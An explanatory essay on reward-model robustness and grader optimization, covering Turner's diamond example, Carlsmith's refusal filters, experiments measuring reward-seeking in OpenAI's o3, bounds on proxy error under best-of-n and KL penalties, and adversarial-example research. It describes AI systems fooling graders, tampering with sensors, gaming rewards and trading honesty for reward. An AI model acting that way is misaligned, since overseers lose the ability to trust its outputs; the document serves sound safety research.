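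The argument is about the goals a trained system pursues. Using a grader to assign rewards during training isn't grader optimization in Turner's sense, because rewards change a network without necessarily becoming its goal. The argument therefore doesn't address much of what goes wrong with reward models. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer regardless of the policy's goals, and training for reward can push a policy toward answers the reward model overrates, even if the policy doesn't represent the score. So a reward model may need to be robust even when the values of the system it trains don't need to be.

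### Wanting diamonds and wanting a high rating

Turner's main example is an AI system that is supposed to make diamonds. Suppose it has three plans and knows exactly what each would do. (The numbers are invented.)

| Plan | Diamonds produced | Grader's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the furnace that makes diamonds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Buy a mine | 600 | 700 |
| Show the grader a pattern that confuses it | 0 | 10,000,000 |

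An agent that wants diamonds improves the furnace, while an agent that wants a high rating shows the grader a pattern that gets a high rating. The second agent hasn't made a mistake, because it gets what it wants. More intelligence would help the first agent make more diamonds and the second find better patterns.

Turner argues against treating the rating as a slightly inaccurate measure of diamonds that would lead to slightly inaccurate results. He compares a person obsessed with pink diamonds with one obsessed with white diamonds. Their goals differ a little, but he expects that both would still make diamonds if they became superintelligent. The agent that wants ratings, however, would stop making diamonds as soon as it found an easier way to get a rating.

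The table oversimplifies the diamond-lover's problem, because a real agent has to estimate how many diamonds a plan will produce, and its learned estimates contain errors. If it searched every possible plan and chose the one with the highest estimate, it would probably choose a plan it had badly overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. Turner accepts this, so he needs a reason to think that an agent with its own values wouldn't search that way.

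### How values could steer a search

Turner describes a value as an influence on decisions that is active only in some situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for candy when they see it or planning to get some when hungry. If one of them disappeared, say the tendency to salivate at the word "candy", the person would still value candy. These tendencies affect which plans the person considers and which one they carry out, but they don't produce a score that the person tries to maximize. Turner concludes that values can have gaps and errors and still lead to roughly the right behaviour.

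An agent that can think about its own thinking has a further defence. Turner imagines a plan that involves simulating a superintelligent manipulator, which would persuade the agent that the plan is wonderful. If the agent worked through the plan in detail, the agent would give it the highest rating a computer can store. But before doing so, the agent can predict that it would be fooled and make few diamonds. In Turner's illustration, it therefore rates examining the plan at −1 and moves on. An agent that wanted only a high rating would examine the plan.

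Turner doesn't think this makes an agent immune. A correspondent suggested the case of a child who wants to work harder, reads some popular neuroscience and asks a friend to operate on his brain, and Turner agreed that this could happen. But he claims that such an agent has no reason to seek out its own errors, so it should meet far fewer of them. Meeting fewer errors could matter a lot, since in the example of the million answers, the proxy did well when the optimizer considered a hundred answers and very badly when it considered all of them.

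It is less clear that a capable agent would search so cautiously. Turner gives a rough program for a diamond-making agent, which he says leaves a lot out. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, accepts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. Nothing in that loop keeps the agent away from plans it overrates. Attacks on image classifiers also work by making small improvements from an ordinary starting point. Protection against overrated plans would have to come from the kinds of change the agent thinks of, or from its ability to predict its own errors, which is also learned.

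One of Turner's readers argued that capable agents outgrow values of this kind. Suppose a hardworking child has to move to a tropical island, where he takes recorded lessons and lives with a grandmother who never disciplines him. His old habits no longer fit, so to keep working he has to make hard work an explicit goal and plan for it. The reader expected a superintelligent system to turn all its values into explicit goals and then optimize them, and the results might look very different from the original habits. Turner expected some changes in a value's strength to alter behaviour abruptly, and he called this a key source of danger.

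### Whose idea of a diamond?

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thought that Turner's objection applied only to simple graders that never change, score plans only by their consequences, and have an enormous range of possible plans to score. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion graded patterns and take a weighted average. It would still work if it lost a few patterns, much as a person who loses one habit can still love candy, and it could lower a plan's score for seeming sketchy.

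Byrnes also argued that Turner had hidden the conflict without resolving it. A grader's concept of a diamond may differ from the programmer's, but so may that of an AI system that values diamonds directly. If the system starts making something that counts as a diamond only by its own concept, the programmer will think it has found a loophole, even though by that concept it has found a good new way to make diamonds.

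After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed their apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added that an actor is a grader-optimizer only if the score is the main or only thing it pursues. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is therefore not a grader-optimizer. The clarification allows for useful graders, but it doesn't settle whose idea of a diamond the system has learned.

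Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, argued more generally that any AI system capable enough to be useful will produce plans that have been strongly selected. Even if the system compares only two or three plans, those plans weren't drawn at random, so something must have made them good candidates. The developers still have to say what the plans are selected for. A rating-seeker might trick the evaluator, while an agent with its own values might have learned the wrong ones in training. A child raised to work hard might come to value difficulty instead, and enrol in harder and harder courses while his grades fall. An AI system rewarded for making diamonds might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks and eventually fill the universe with quartz.

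A commenter who defended Turner replied that the grader design has an extra way to fail. Developers would have to make the actor pursue the grader's score and also make the grader impossible to exploit. With the other design, they would only have to make the agent want diamonds, and the agent would then use its own intelligence to avoid being fooled about them.

Shah accepted the logic but doubted that the two problems are separate. To teach a system the right values, developers must reward the right behaviour, so they need to judge behaviour correctly. If they can do that, they already have a good grader. He admitted that this argument was loose, since a grader that is 80% of the way there might be good enough for teaching values, while one under constant attack might have to be at 99% or better.

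Turner's case depends heavily on that gap, which could be large. Early in training, developers are grading a weak system that probably isn't trying to deceive them, which is much easier than grading a superintelligent system that is. The gap would shrink if the system became capable of deception before its values had settled. By the end of the exchange, Turner's defender agreed that the advantage of direct values wasn't obvious, though he still found them more promising. Shah thought it was unclear which design was better. He also expected most AI systems in the near to medium term to have direct goals, even if developers used graders to train them.

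### Following instructions instead of optimizing the future

Carlsmith reaches a related conclusion without relying on Turner's account of values. He wants developers to build systems that follow instructions safely, rather than ones that optimize long-term goals extremely hard. Such a system would have to refuse actions such as lying to its developers, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

He thinks that refusing bad actions tolerates more error than pursuing the best possible outcome. An honest person rules out lies and chooses among the remaining options for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest thing anyone could do. Their idea of honesty works as a filter, and applying a filter is a classification task.

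Carlsmith compares recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph with creating the most catlike image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat may be good enough for recognizing cats, but creating the most catlike image would push the concept to its extreme. He therefore takes some encouragement from image classifiers, which often work well even on pictures unlike their training data. An AI system's concept of a forbidden action could likewise be slightly odd but reliable.

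His example is "schmonesty", an invented concept that agrees with honesty throughout training and testing but differs in some other cases. An AI system that cares about schmonesty is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases and does something catastrophic there. People also disagree about what honesty requires in far-fetched situations, yet they can still trust each other in ordinary ones. Even a system that tried to be as schmonest as possible would have no obvious reason to take over the world, whereas a system with almost any long-term goal would find power useful.

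Carlsmith points out that there are arguments for the fragility of long-term values but no comparable argument that a small error in a system's rules for obedience would lead to catastrophe. This is a fair complaint about the case for pessimism, but it doesn't show that the rules would hold. The comparison with image classifiers also overlooks that a classifier usually receives whatever photographs people happen to take, while a filter inside a capable agent would receive plans from a planner pursuing a goal.

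Suppose the filter wrongly passes 1% of harmful plans. If the planner proposes 100 harmful plans and the filter's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. As with best-of-n, repeated search makes a failure likely even though the error rate is small.

Carlsmith calls this problem by its usual name, the "nearest unblocked neighbor". If developers forbid lying, the system may find a way to take power without saying anything it counts as a lie. He considers the problem most serious when a system has many easy routes to power, which is one reason he also wants developers to restrict what AI systems can do. In reply, a reader objects that Carlsmith's rules would still conflict with the system's planning. The reader would prefer a system whose main goal is to keep people in control, so that planning toward its goal would also lead it to obey.

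Carlsmith makes other concessions. The rules need the right weight, because a system will override a rule it weights too lightly and may become uselessly cautious about one it weights too heavily. A system might also behave well in tests in order to mislead its developers, which image classifiers don't do. And an AI system that could destroy the world must meet a far higher standard of reliability than an image classifier. He hopes that somewhat more capable systems, if they follow instructions about as reliably as today's chatbots, could do enough safety research to give people better options than depending on strange, poorly understood motives.

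### Telling the designs apart in a trained model

Developers who train a system with rewards can't directly choose whether it will want diamonds or high ratings, and they may not be able to tell afterwards which it wants. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model that pursues the grader's judgement and one that pursues the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A test to distinguish them therefore has to make the two objectives conflict.

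Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, did this by changing what models believed about their graders. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

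grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops).

If the copies used comprehensions 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points. The opposing authority is meant to rule out the possibility that a model has learned only that graders like comprehensions, and might use them because it assumes that users like them too.

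To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to an open model that another group had trained to cheat for reward. That model's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. They then tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run meant to increase ability, with no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training, while the influence of the other authorities stayed small.

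The pattern also appeared in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. The honesty of a late version of o3 depended heavily on whether it believed that graders reward honesty or finishing the task at any cost. An early version was much less sensitive to this belief.

These results weaken the suggestion that developers can avoid the danger by not choosing the grader design, since ordinary training seems able to push a model toward it. They don't show that o3 was a grader-optimizer in Turner's full sense. The test measures how much a model's beliefs about the grader affect its behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, or how hard the model would search for ways to fool a grader.

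Turner has proposed a stricter test, which gives a system a clear choice between getting more reward without finishing the task and finishing the task for no extra reward. After standard training that never told it to maximize reward, the system would have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. He predicted that this wouldn't happen, but he considers it more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

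A system could pass all of these tests and still value quartz. To detect that, testers have to separate the intended goal from whatever accompanied it in training. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Moving the coin would expose that mistake. For a goal as broad as helpfulness, testers would first have to work out what else the training had rewarded.

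## Does a small average error limit what an optimizer can lose?

A small average error limits how much an optimizer can lose only if there is also a limit on the largest error or on how far the optimizer can move away from the data. Fairly simple mathematics shows how strict that second limit must be.

### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the proxy's score never differs from the true value by more than e, so that |P(x) − V(x)| ≤ e for every input x. Let x\* be the input with the highest score and g the input that is really best. Then

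V(x\*) ≥ P(x\*) − e ≥ P(g) − e ≥ V(g) − 2e.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no input scores higher than x\* on the proxy. Even a perfect optimizer therefore loses at most 2e, however many inputs there are. It loses that much only if the proxy scores the best input too low by e and a worse one too high by e. With e = 0.05, an answer worth 0.8 can tie with one worth 0.9.

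Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that small differences between an AI system's values and human values would be disastrous. In a reply, AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein agree that differences would be fine if they were small in every situation. But they expect the learned objective to be nearly perfect in situations that people easily understand and completely wrong in some others. Their example is an AI system that tampers with its sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching. A reward model could be right about nearly all normal situations and still give the tampering a high score.

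Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, likewise found that a limit of this kind doesn't fit many realistic cases. In one of their traffic simulations, a few self-driving cars were supposed to shorten everyone's commute, and the proxy was average speed. Higher average speed goes with shorter commutes when the cars drive much as people do. But cars optimized for average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely, and the proxy's error grew the longer they waited.

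A test set can't establish the value of e either. In the example of the million answers, e is 1.1, but most tests on 1,000 random answers would find no error. An e of 1.1 limits the loss only to 2.2, which is useless when values run from 0 to 1.

### When the optimizer stays close to the data

A second result uses the average error. Let Q be the distribution of answers after optimization, and suppose that no answer has become more than C times as likely as it was in the data, so that Q(x) ≤ C·D(x) for every x. Then

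Σ Q(x)·|P(x) − V(x)| ≤ C · Σ D(x)·|P(x) − V(x)|.

The left side is the mean error after optimization, and the sum on the right is the average-case error, so optimization can multiply the average error by at most C. Researchers use "coverage" to mean how much probability the training data gives to the inputs an optimized policy produces. Good coverage means a small C. If the policy produces an input that has no chance of appearing in the data, C is infinite and the result gives no limit on the error.

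For best-of-n, C is at most n. Best-of-n can return an answer x only if x is among the n draws. Each draw has probability D(x) of being x, so the probability that at least one of them is x is at most n·D(x).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that, when no two answers have the same score, best-of-n returns answer x with probability exactly Fⁿ − (F − p)ⁿ. Here p is the original probability of x, and F is the total probability of answers that score no higher than x. A rare answer at the top of the ranking becomes nearly n times as likely, while best-of-10 cuts the probability of a rare answer in the middle to about a fiftieth of its original value. Overrated answers tend to be near the top, where the increase is largest.

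In the example of the million answers, the average error is 0.00011, which gives these limits:

| Answers considered (n) | Limit on the winner's mean error | Actual mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00011 | 0.00011 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 1.1 |

The limit is very close to the actual loss for small n because every faulty answer in the example ranks at the top. At n = 10,000 the limit is too high, because some sets of draws contain several faulty answers and only one of them can be selected.

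Together, the two results limit how much true value is lost by using the proxy instead of a perfect judge to choose among the same n answers. The loss is at most the amount by which the proxy's score is too high for its own choice, plus the amount by which it is too low for the judge's choice. Both answers come from the same n draws, so each error averages at most n times the average-case error. The expected loss is therefore at most 2n times the average-case error, or 0.022 for best-of-100 in the example.

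To use this limit, developers have to know the average error, which they can only estimate from tests. If they test m random answers and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in m answers are faulty. The probability that best-of-n returns a faulty answer is then below about 3n/m. Getting that below 1% for best-of-100 requires testing about 30,000 random answers without finding a fault, which is 300 times as many answers as the search itself samples.

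### Other measures of error and distance

Theorists often work with the mean squared error, s, which counts large errors more heavily. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* to prove an upper limit on how far best-of-n falls short of some better policy. The limit has two parts. The first shrinks roughly as 1/n, because more draws are likelier to include a good answer. The second grows as √(n·s), because more draws also make it likelier that the top-scoring answer is one the proxy scores too highly. They also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate.

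In the example, s is 0.000121, so √(n·s) is 0.11 at n = 100 and 1.1 at n = 10,000. This is ten times looser than the limit in the table at n = 100 and equal to it at n = 10,000.

A better method of choosing among the answers can't remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that relies on the original policy and the proxy, there are cases in which it falls short of a better policy by at least ¼·√(K·s). K measures how much more likely the better policy's answers are under that policy than under the original one, averaged over those answers. The proxy can underrate good answers as well as overrate bad ones, and underrating a good answer that the original policy rarely gives adds little to the average error.

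C is a very strict measure because it depends only on the answer whose probability grew the most. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is less strict. To calculate it, average the square of Q(x)/D(x) over the data and subtract 1. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that the proxy misjudges an optimized policy's average value by at most √(1 + χ²)·√s. The limit they derive multiplies factors for two sources of poor coverage, because users may ask different questions from those in the training data and the policy may give different answers.

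Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation r between score and true value on ordinary behaviour. They prove that

gain in true value ≥ (1/r) · [gain in score − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

where each gain is measured from the original policy, in standard deviations. The correlation in the example is 0.9993. For best-of-100, the formula guarantees an average true value of at least 0.91, and the actual figure is 0.98. For best-of-1,000 the guarantee is 0.76 and the actual value 0.90. For best-of-10,000 they are 0.31 and 0.37, both worse than a random answer. The formula therefore gives useful warning, but only to someone who knows the correlation. A developer whose test missed every fault would estimate a correlation of exactly 1 and conclude that any amount of optimization was safe.

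Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, so the share of pairs they rank wrongly may seem a more natural measure of error. The proxy in the example ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, combine this measure with a matching measure of success, the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a random answer from the original policy. They show that by these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is about as good as any method can be. If n is too large, it still picks answers that score well only on the proxy. They also show that a low rate of wrongly ranked pairs doesn't ensure a small loss of true value, because the rate ignores how much worse the wrong answer is.

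Most of these results combine an error with a measure of coverage, and coverage is usually the part that can become very large. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that when scores have a fixed range, the error has a maximum but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. Its method therefore focuses on choosing which answers to label so that they cover the kinds of answers the policy may end up giving.

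### When nothing limits the search

A full search puts all of its probability on x\*, so C is 1/D(x\*). In the example, C is 1,000,000 and the limit on the error is 110. C can be much larger for real language models. If a policy gives each word of a particular 100-word answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. A proxy could overrate that answer by the full range of possible values and add only 10⁻³⁰ to its average error. A small average error therefore puts almost no limit on what an unlimited search can lose.

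Fluri and colleagues worked this out for reward learning in general in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their setting includes tasks with many steps, in which a policy moves through a series of states and takes an action in each. For a chatbot that answers one question, the state is the question and the action is the answer. They fix an error tolerance ε and a regret limit L, where regret runs from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. A data distribution D is safe if the following holds for every possible reward model:

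- If the reward model's average error under D is at most ε, as a fraction of the range of the true reward,
- then every policy that is optimal for that reward model has regret below L.

A single reward model that breaks this rule makes D unsafe.

The first theorem is encouraging. It shows that if D gives some probability to every combination of state and action, then for any regret limit there is an ε small enough to make D safe. As the average error shrinks toward zero, the error at each combination must shrink too, until the policies that are best under the reward model are also close to best under the true reward.

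How small ε has to be is less encouraging. Fluri and colleagues prove that D is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 · (range of J / range of R) · min D · L.

R is the true reward for a single action, J is the total reward a policy collects, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The important factor is min D, the probability of the least likely combination of state and action. The paper also shows that nobody can improve this limit by more than a factor of √2.

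For the million answers, min D is 0.000001. The task has only one step, so the factors in front of min D reduce to 1/√2. Keeping regret below 0.1 requires an average error below about 0.00000007. The proxy's error of 0.00011 looked excellent in testing, but it is about 1,600 times that limit.

In the one-step case, a bad answer can beat the best one only if the proxy's errors on the two answers add up to at least the difference in their true values, which is at least L. Each answer has a probability of at least min D, so these errors contribute at least L·min D to the average error. An average error below L·min D therefore rules out the mistake, but a larger one does not. Checking for an error this small would take about three million random tests, which is more than the number of answers.

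### How to build a bad reward model

In practice developers would choose a tolerance first and collect data afterwards. Fluri and colleagues show that for any fixed tolerance, D is unsafe if there is a policy with regret of at least L whose states and actions have a total probability below ε in the data. They prove it by constructing a reward model:

1. Take the bad policy and list every combination of state and action that it can reach.
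2. Copy the true reward for everything that isn't on the list.
3. For everything on the list, set the reward slightly above the highest true reward.

The bad policy now earns the maximum reward at every step, so it is optimal for this reward model. The reward model is wrong only on the list, which has a probability below ε, so the average error stays within the tolerance. In the example of the million answers, if the proxy scored a single worthless answer at 1.1 and all the others correctly, its average error would be 0.0000011, a hundredth of what it was, and a full search would still return the worthless answer.

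Collecting data on the neglected answers fixes this if there are only a few kinds of bad behaviour. But suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies, and no two of them ever take the same action in the same state. The probabilities in D add up to 1, so D can't give substantial probability to all of them. Fluri and colleagues conclude that in this case every data distribution is unsafe. They think this could well happen with chatbots, which can phrase a harmful answer in a great many styles.

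The million answers meet this condition. At a tolerance of 0.00011, about 9,100 separate bad policies are enough. Roughly 100,000 of the answers are worth 0.1 or less, and a policy of always giving any one of them counts as a separate bad policy. So no choice of training data would guarantee regret below 0.9.

Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test for safety when nothing restrains the optimizer. The test is whether D satisfies a set of linear inequalities. Calculating these inequalities requires the true reward, which developers don't have, so the test is useful only for theory and toy problems.

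### When a penalty holds the policy back

Developers rarely optimize a language model without restraint. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the original one, most often λ times the KL divergence, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved. (How well such penalties work in experiments is a separate matter.)

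Fluri and colleagues obtain similar results when training includes a penalty. If D covers everything and the original policy leaves room for improvement even after the penalty, a small enough average error guarantees that training will improve on the original policy. But D is again unsafe if the worst possible policy keeps to states and actions whose total probability in D is below ε/(1 + K), where K is a constant that depends on the task, the regret limit and the penalty. The threshold includes K because the bad reward model's errors must now add enough reward to outweigh the penalty, and larger errors fit within the tolerance only if they are rarer. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar theorem for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty. It applies when every question has at least one bad answer that the original policy is sufficiently unlikely to give, which they expect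 to be true of real language models.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent a large loss when the average error is small. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each answer x a probability proportional to D(x)·exp(P(x)/λ), where D(x) is the answer's original probability, P(x) is its proxy score, and λ is the penalty's weight. Suppose λ is 0.1, a worthless answer has an original probability of one in a billion, and all other answers score between 0 and 1. If the proxy gives the worthless answer a score of 3.6, the policy will produce it more than 99% of the time, but the proxy's average error will rise by only 0.0000000036. If the answer were a thousand times rarer, a score about 0.7 higher would have the same effect on the policy and add far less to the average error.

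KL divergence uses the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become, so it can stay small even when a tiny probability increases enormously. Consider a policy that gives a one-in-a-billion answer 10% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about 1.75. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.77 for best-of-15. But C is 100 million for the first policy and at most 15 for best-of-15. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing chi-squared divergence instead, partly because it rises much faster when a policy favours answers that were very unlikely before.

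Capping the scores also helps here, although it made no difference to a full search. If every score lies between 0 and 1, a KL penalty of strength λ keeps C at or below exp(1/λ). For λ = 0.1, this bound is about 22,000, so the average error of 0.00011 gives a useless limit of 2.4 on the mean error. For λ = 0.2, the bound is 148 and the limit is a good one, 0.016. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how strong the penalty is.

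Developers can also stop optimizing early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* derives a rule that provably stops before further optimization of an imperfect proxy makes the true result worse, and it bounds the remaining regret.

### Would training produce the bad reward model?

The negative results show that a bad reward model exists within the error tolerance, but not that training would produce it. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this. They treat training as a black box because they saw no other assumption they could work with mathematically, and they note that deep learning often does better than worst-case analysis suggests. They call their results "weak evidence" that current methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. Their theorem about human feedback accounts for the usual training objective and the KL penalty, but it too only establishes that a bad reward model is possible.

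This leaves a large gap between the theorems and practice. The training data contain few or no examples from the region where the constructed reward model is wrong, so the scores there depend on how the network generalizes from other examples. It might generalize that harmful answers are bad even with cat emojis between the words, in which case training would never produce the constructed reward model. Or it might treat the emojis as a sign of a friendly answer.

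To close the gap, theorists would have to show which reward models a given training method tends to produce and how those models behave on inputs that are rare in the data. Fluri and colleagues consider this the most promising direction for further research. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) do this for a very simple case in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*. Each input is a list of random numbers, and the true reward depends only on one weighted sum of them, whose weights the network has to learn. They prove that a small network trained by a version of gradient descent finds these weights. They then prove an upper bound on how much true reward a policy loses by following the network's scores under a KL penalty.

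Their limit leaves a range of acceptable penalty strengths. A weaker penalty lets the policy pursue more reward but also amplifies the errors that remain after training. The range narrows when developers use an imperfect proxy to decide which training examples to weight most. This result is relevant because it concerns a network that training actually produces. But human judgements of an answer depend on far more than one weighted sum, and nobody has a comparable proof for a reward model of realistic size.

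Researchers could also narrow the gap experimentally by training many reward models on the same data, searching each one for answers it overrates, and counting how often the search succeeds. For image classifiers, the answer is already fairly clear, because Szegedy and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks and found errors close to every image they tried.

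## Why do accurate models have points where they fail badly?

Researchers still disagree about why a network that classifies almost every test image correctly misclassifies slightly altered copies of the same images. The explanations imply different fixes. If the errors are accidents of training, better training should remove them. But if they come from patterns that help the network classify ordinary images, removing the errors means giving up those patterns.

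Szegedy and colleagues found that images altered to fool one network often fool another. The two networks may even give an altered image the same wrong label. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites this as evidence against the idea that a network resembles a hastily written program, with bugs wherever nobody tested it, since two such programs would be unlikely to have the same bug.

### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

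Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the networks have learned real patterns that people don't notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two classes, the label y is 1 or −1. Then:

- A feature is **useful** if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ above 0. On average, it points toward the right label.
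- A feature is **robustly useful** if E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ above 0, where δ is any change the attacker may make. It still points toward the right label after the most damaging change to each image.
- A useful feature is **non-robust** if it fails the second test.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows that when a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its usefulness under attack equals its ordinary usefulness minus the furthest the attacker can move it. Suppose ear shape has a usefulness of 0.6 and the attacker can move it by 0.1, which leaves 0.5. A faint texture might have a usefulness of 0.4, but if the same attacker can move it by 0.9, its usefulness drops to −0.5 and it points toward the wrong label.

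Ordinary training has no reason to avoid the texture, which lowers the average loss on unaltered images.

### Training on images without the breakable patterns

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by changing the training images but not the training method. They started with an adversarially trained network, which they assumed had learned mostly robust features. For each training image, they picked a second image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the first. They gave the adjusted image the first image's label. Because they had picked the second image without regard to that label, whatever remained of it couldn't help predict the label.

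They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Each attack could change an image only up to a fixed total size.

| Training images | Training method | Unaltered test images | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
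| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Filtered through the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Filtered through the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the filtered images got almost half the test images right under the smaller attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the originals. So the weakness depends on the data as well as on the training method. This isn't an easier way to make a network robust, though, because it requires an adversarially trained network to begin with, and the new network was much less robust than that one.

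### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment kept only the breakable patterns. Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label, and recorded the new label as the correct one. To a person, the resulting images look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a clear picture of a cat labelled "dog".

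They trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on normal images with their true labels. Here, ImageNet-9 is a set of larger photographs in nine classes.

| New labels | Accuracy on CIFAR10 | Accuracy on ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original images and labels) | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on either set. The fixed rule makes the test especially hard because if every cat is labeled "dog", a network that learns from visible shapes will call a normal cat a dog. The new network could recognize a normal cat only by using cat-like patterns invisible to people, which the tiny changes had linked to the label "cat".

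The experiment with random labels is weaker evidence than the one with labels assigned by a fixed rule. Goh (2019) points out in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the small changes could also have carried faint traces of robust features. A simple classifier restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR10 after training on the randomly labelled images, so such traces explain some of the accuracy in that experiment. After training on the images labelled by the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing.

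On this account, the failure is a product of successful learning. The network found patterns that hold both in the training images and in new images from the same source. Testing on more images from that source would only confirm that the patterns work. The account also explains why different networks share errors, since networks trained on similar data can learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned best from the relabelled images were also most easily fooled by attacks designed for the original network.

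The formal definition supports a weaker conclusion than the experiments do. Goh shows that an equal mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one can count as useful and non-robust, even when the data contain no fragile pattern that predicts anything. Such a mixture can't explain the result of the fixed-rule experiment, because an attack on it would change only the useless part, and a new network could learn nothing helpful from that change.

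### Errors that are only bugs

Nakkiran built adversarial examples that contain no useful patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), part of a published discussion of the work by Ilyas and colleagues, he altered images so that they fooled one network but ten others, trained on the same data, still labeled them correctly. He then tested the altered images on a newly trained network.

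| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small change to each pixel | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, small change to each pixel | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, small total change | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's, small total change | 99.3% | 1.7% |

When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his own per-pixel attack, the new network learned the wrong labels and got only 2.5% of normal images right, compared with 23.7% when he used the ordinary attack. So the original network had many errors that were specific to it, and an attacker could find them by searching.

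He also designed a task in which useful but breakable patterns can't be the cause. The images are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a standard network until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after a single pass through the data gave a robust network. (People's comparisons of chatbot answers are also noisy, so a reward model that fits every comparison might develop similar faults.)

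Ilyas and his co-authors accepted these results. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they explain that they never meant to deny that bugs exist. They claim that fixing the bugs won't be enough, because the useful but breakable patterns will remain. Nakkiran's experiments don't contradict that claim, and his failure to make the bugs transfer supports the idea that shared errors come from shared patterns.

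Non-robust features could be artifacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the objects, or small details of the objects that people also use to recognize them, such as a cat's whiskers. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) investigated this in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*. They trained networks on the relabelled images, so that the networks would learn only non-robust features, and tested them on images filtered to keep only robust ones. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than chance.

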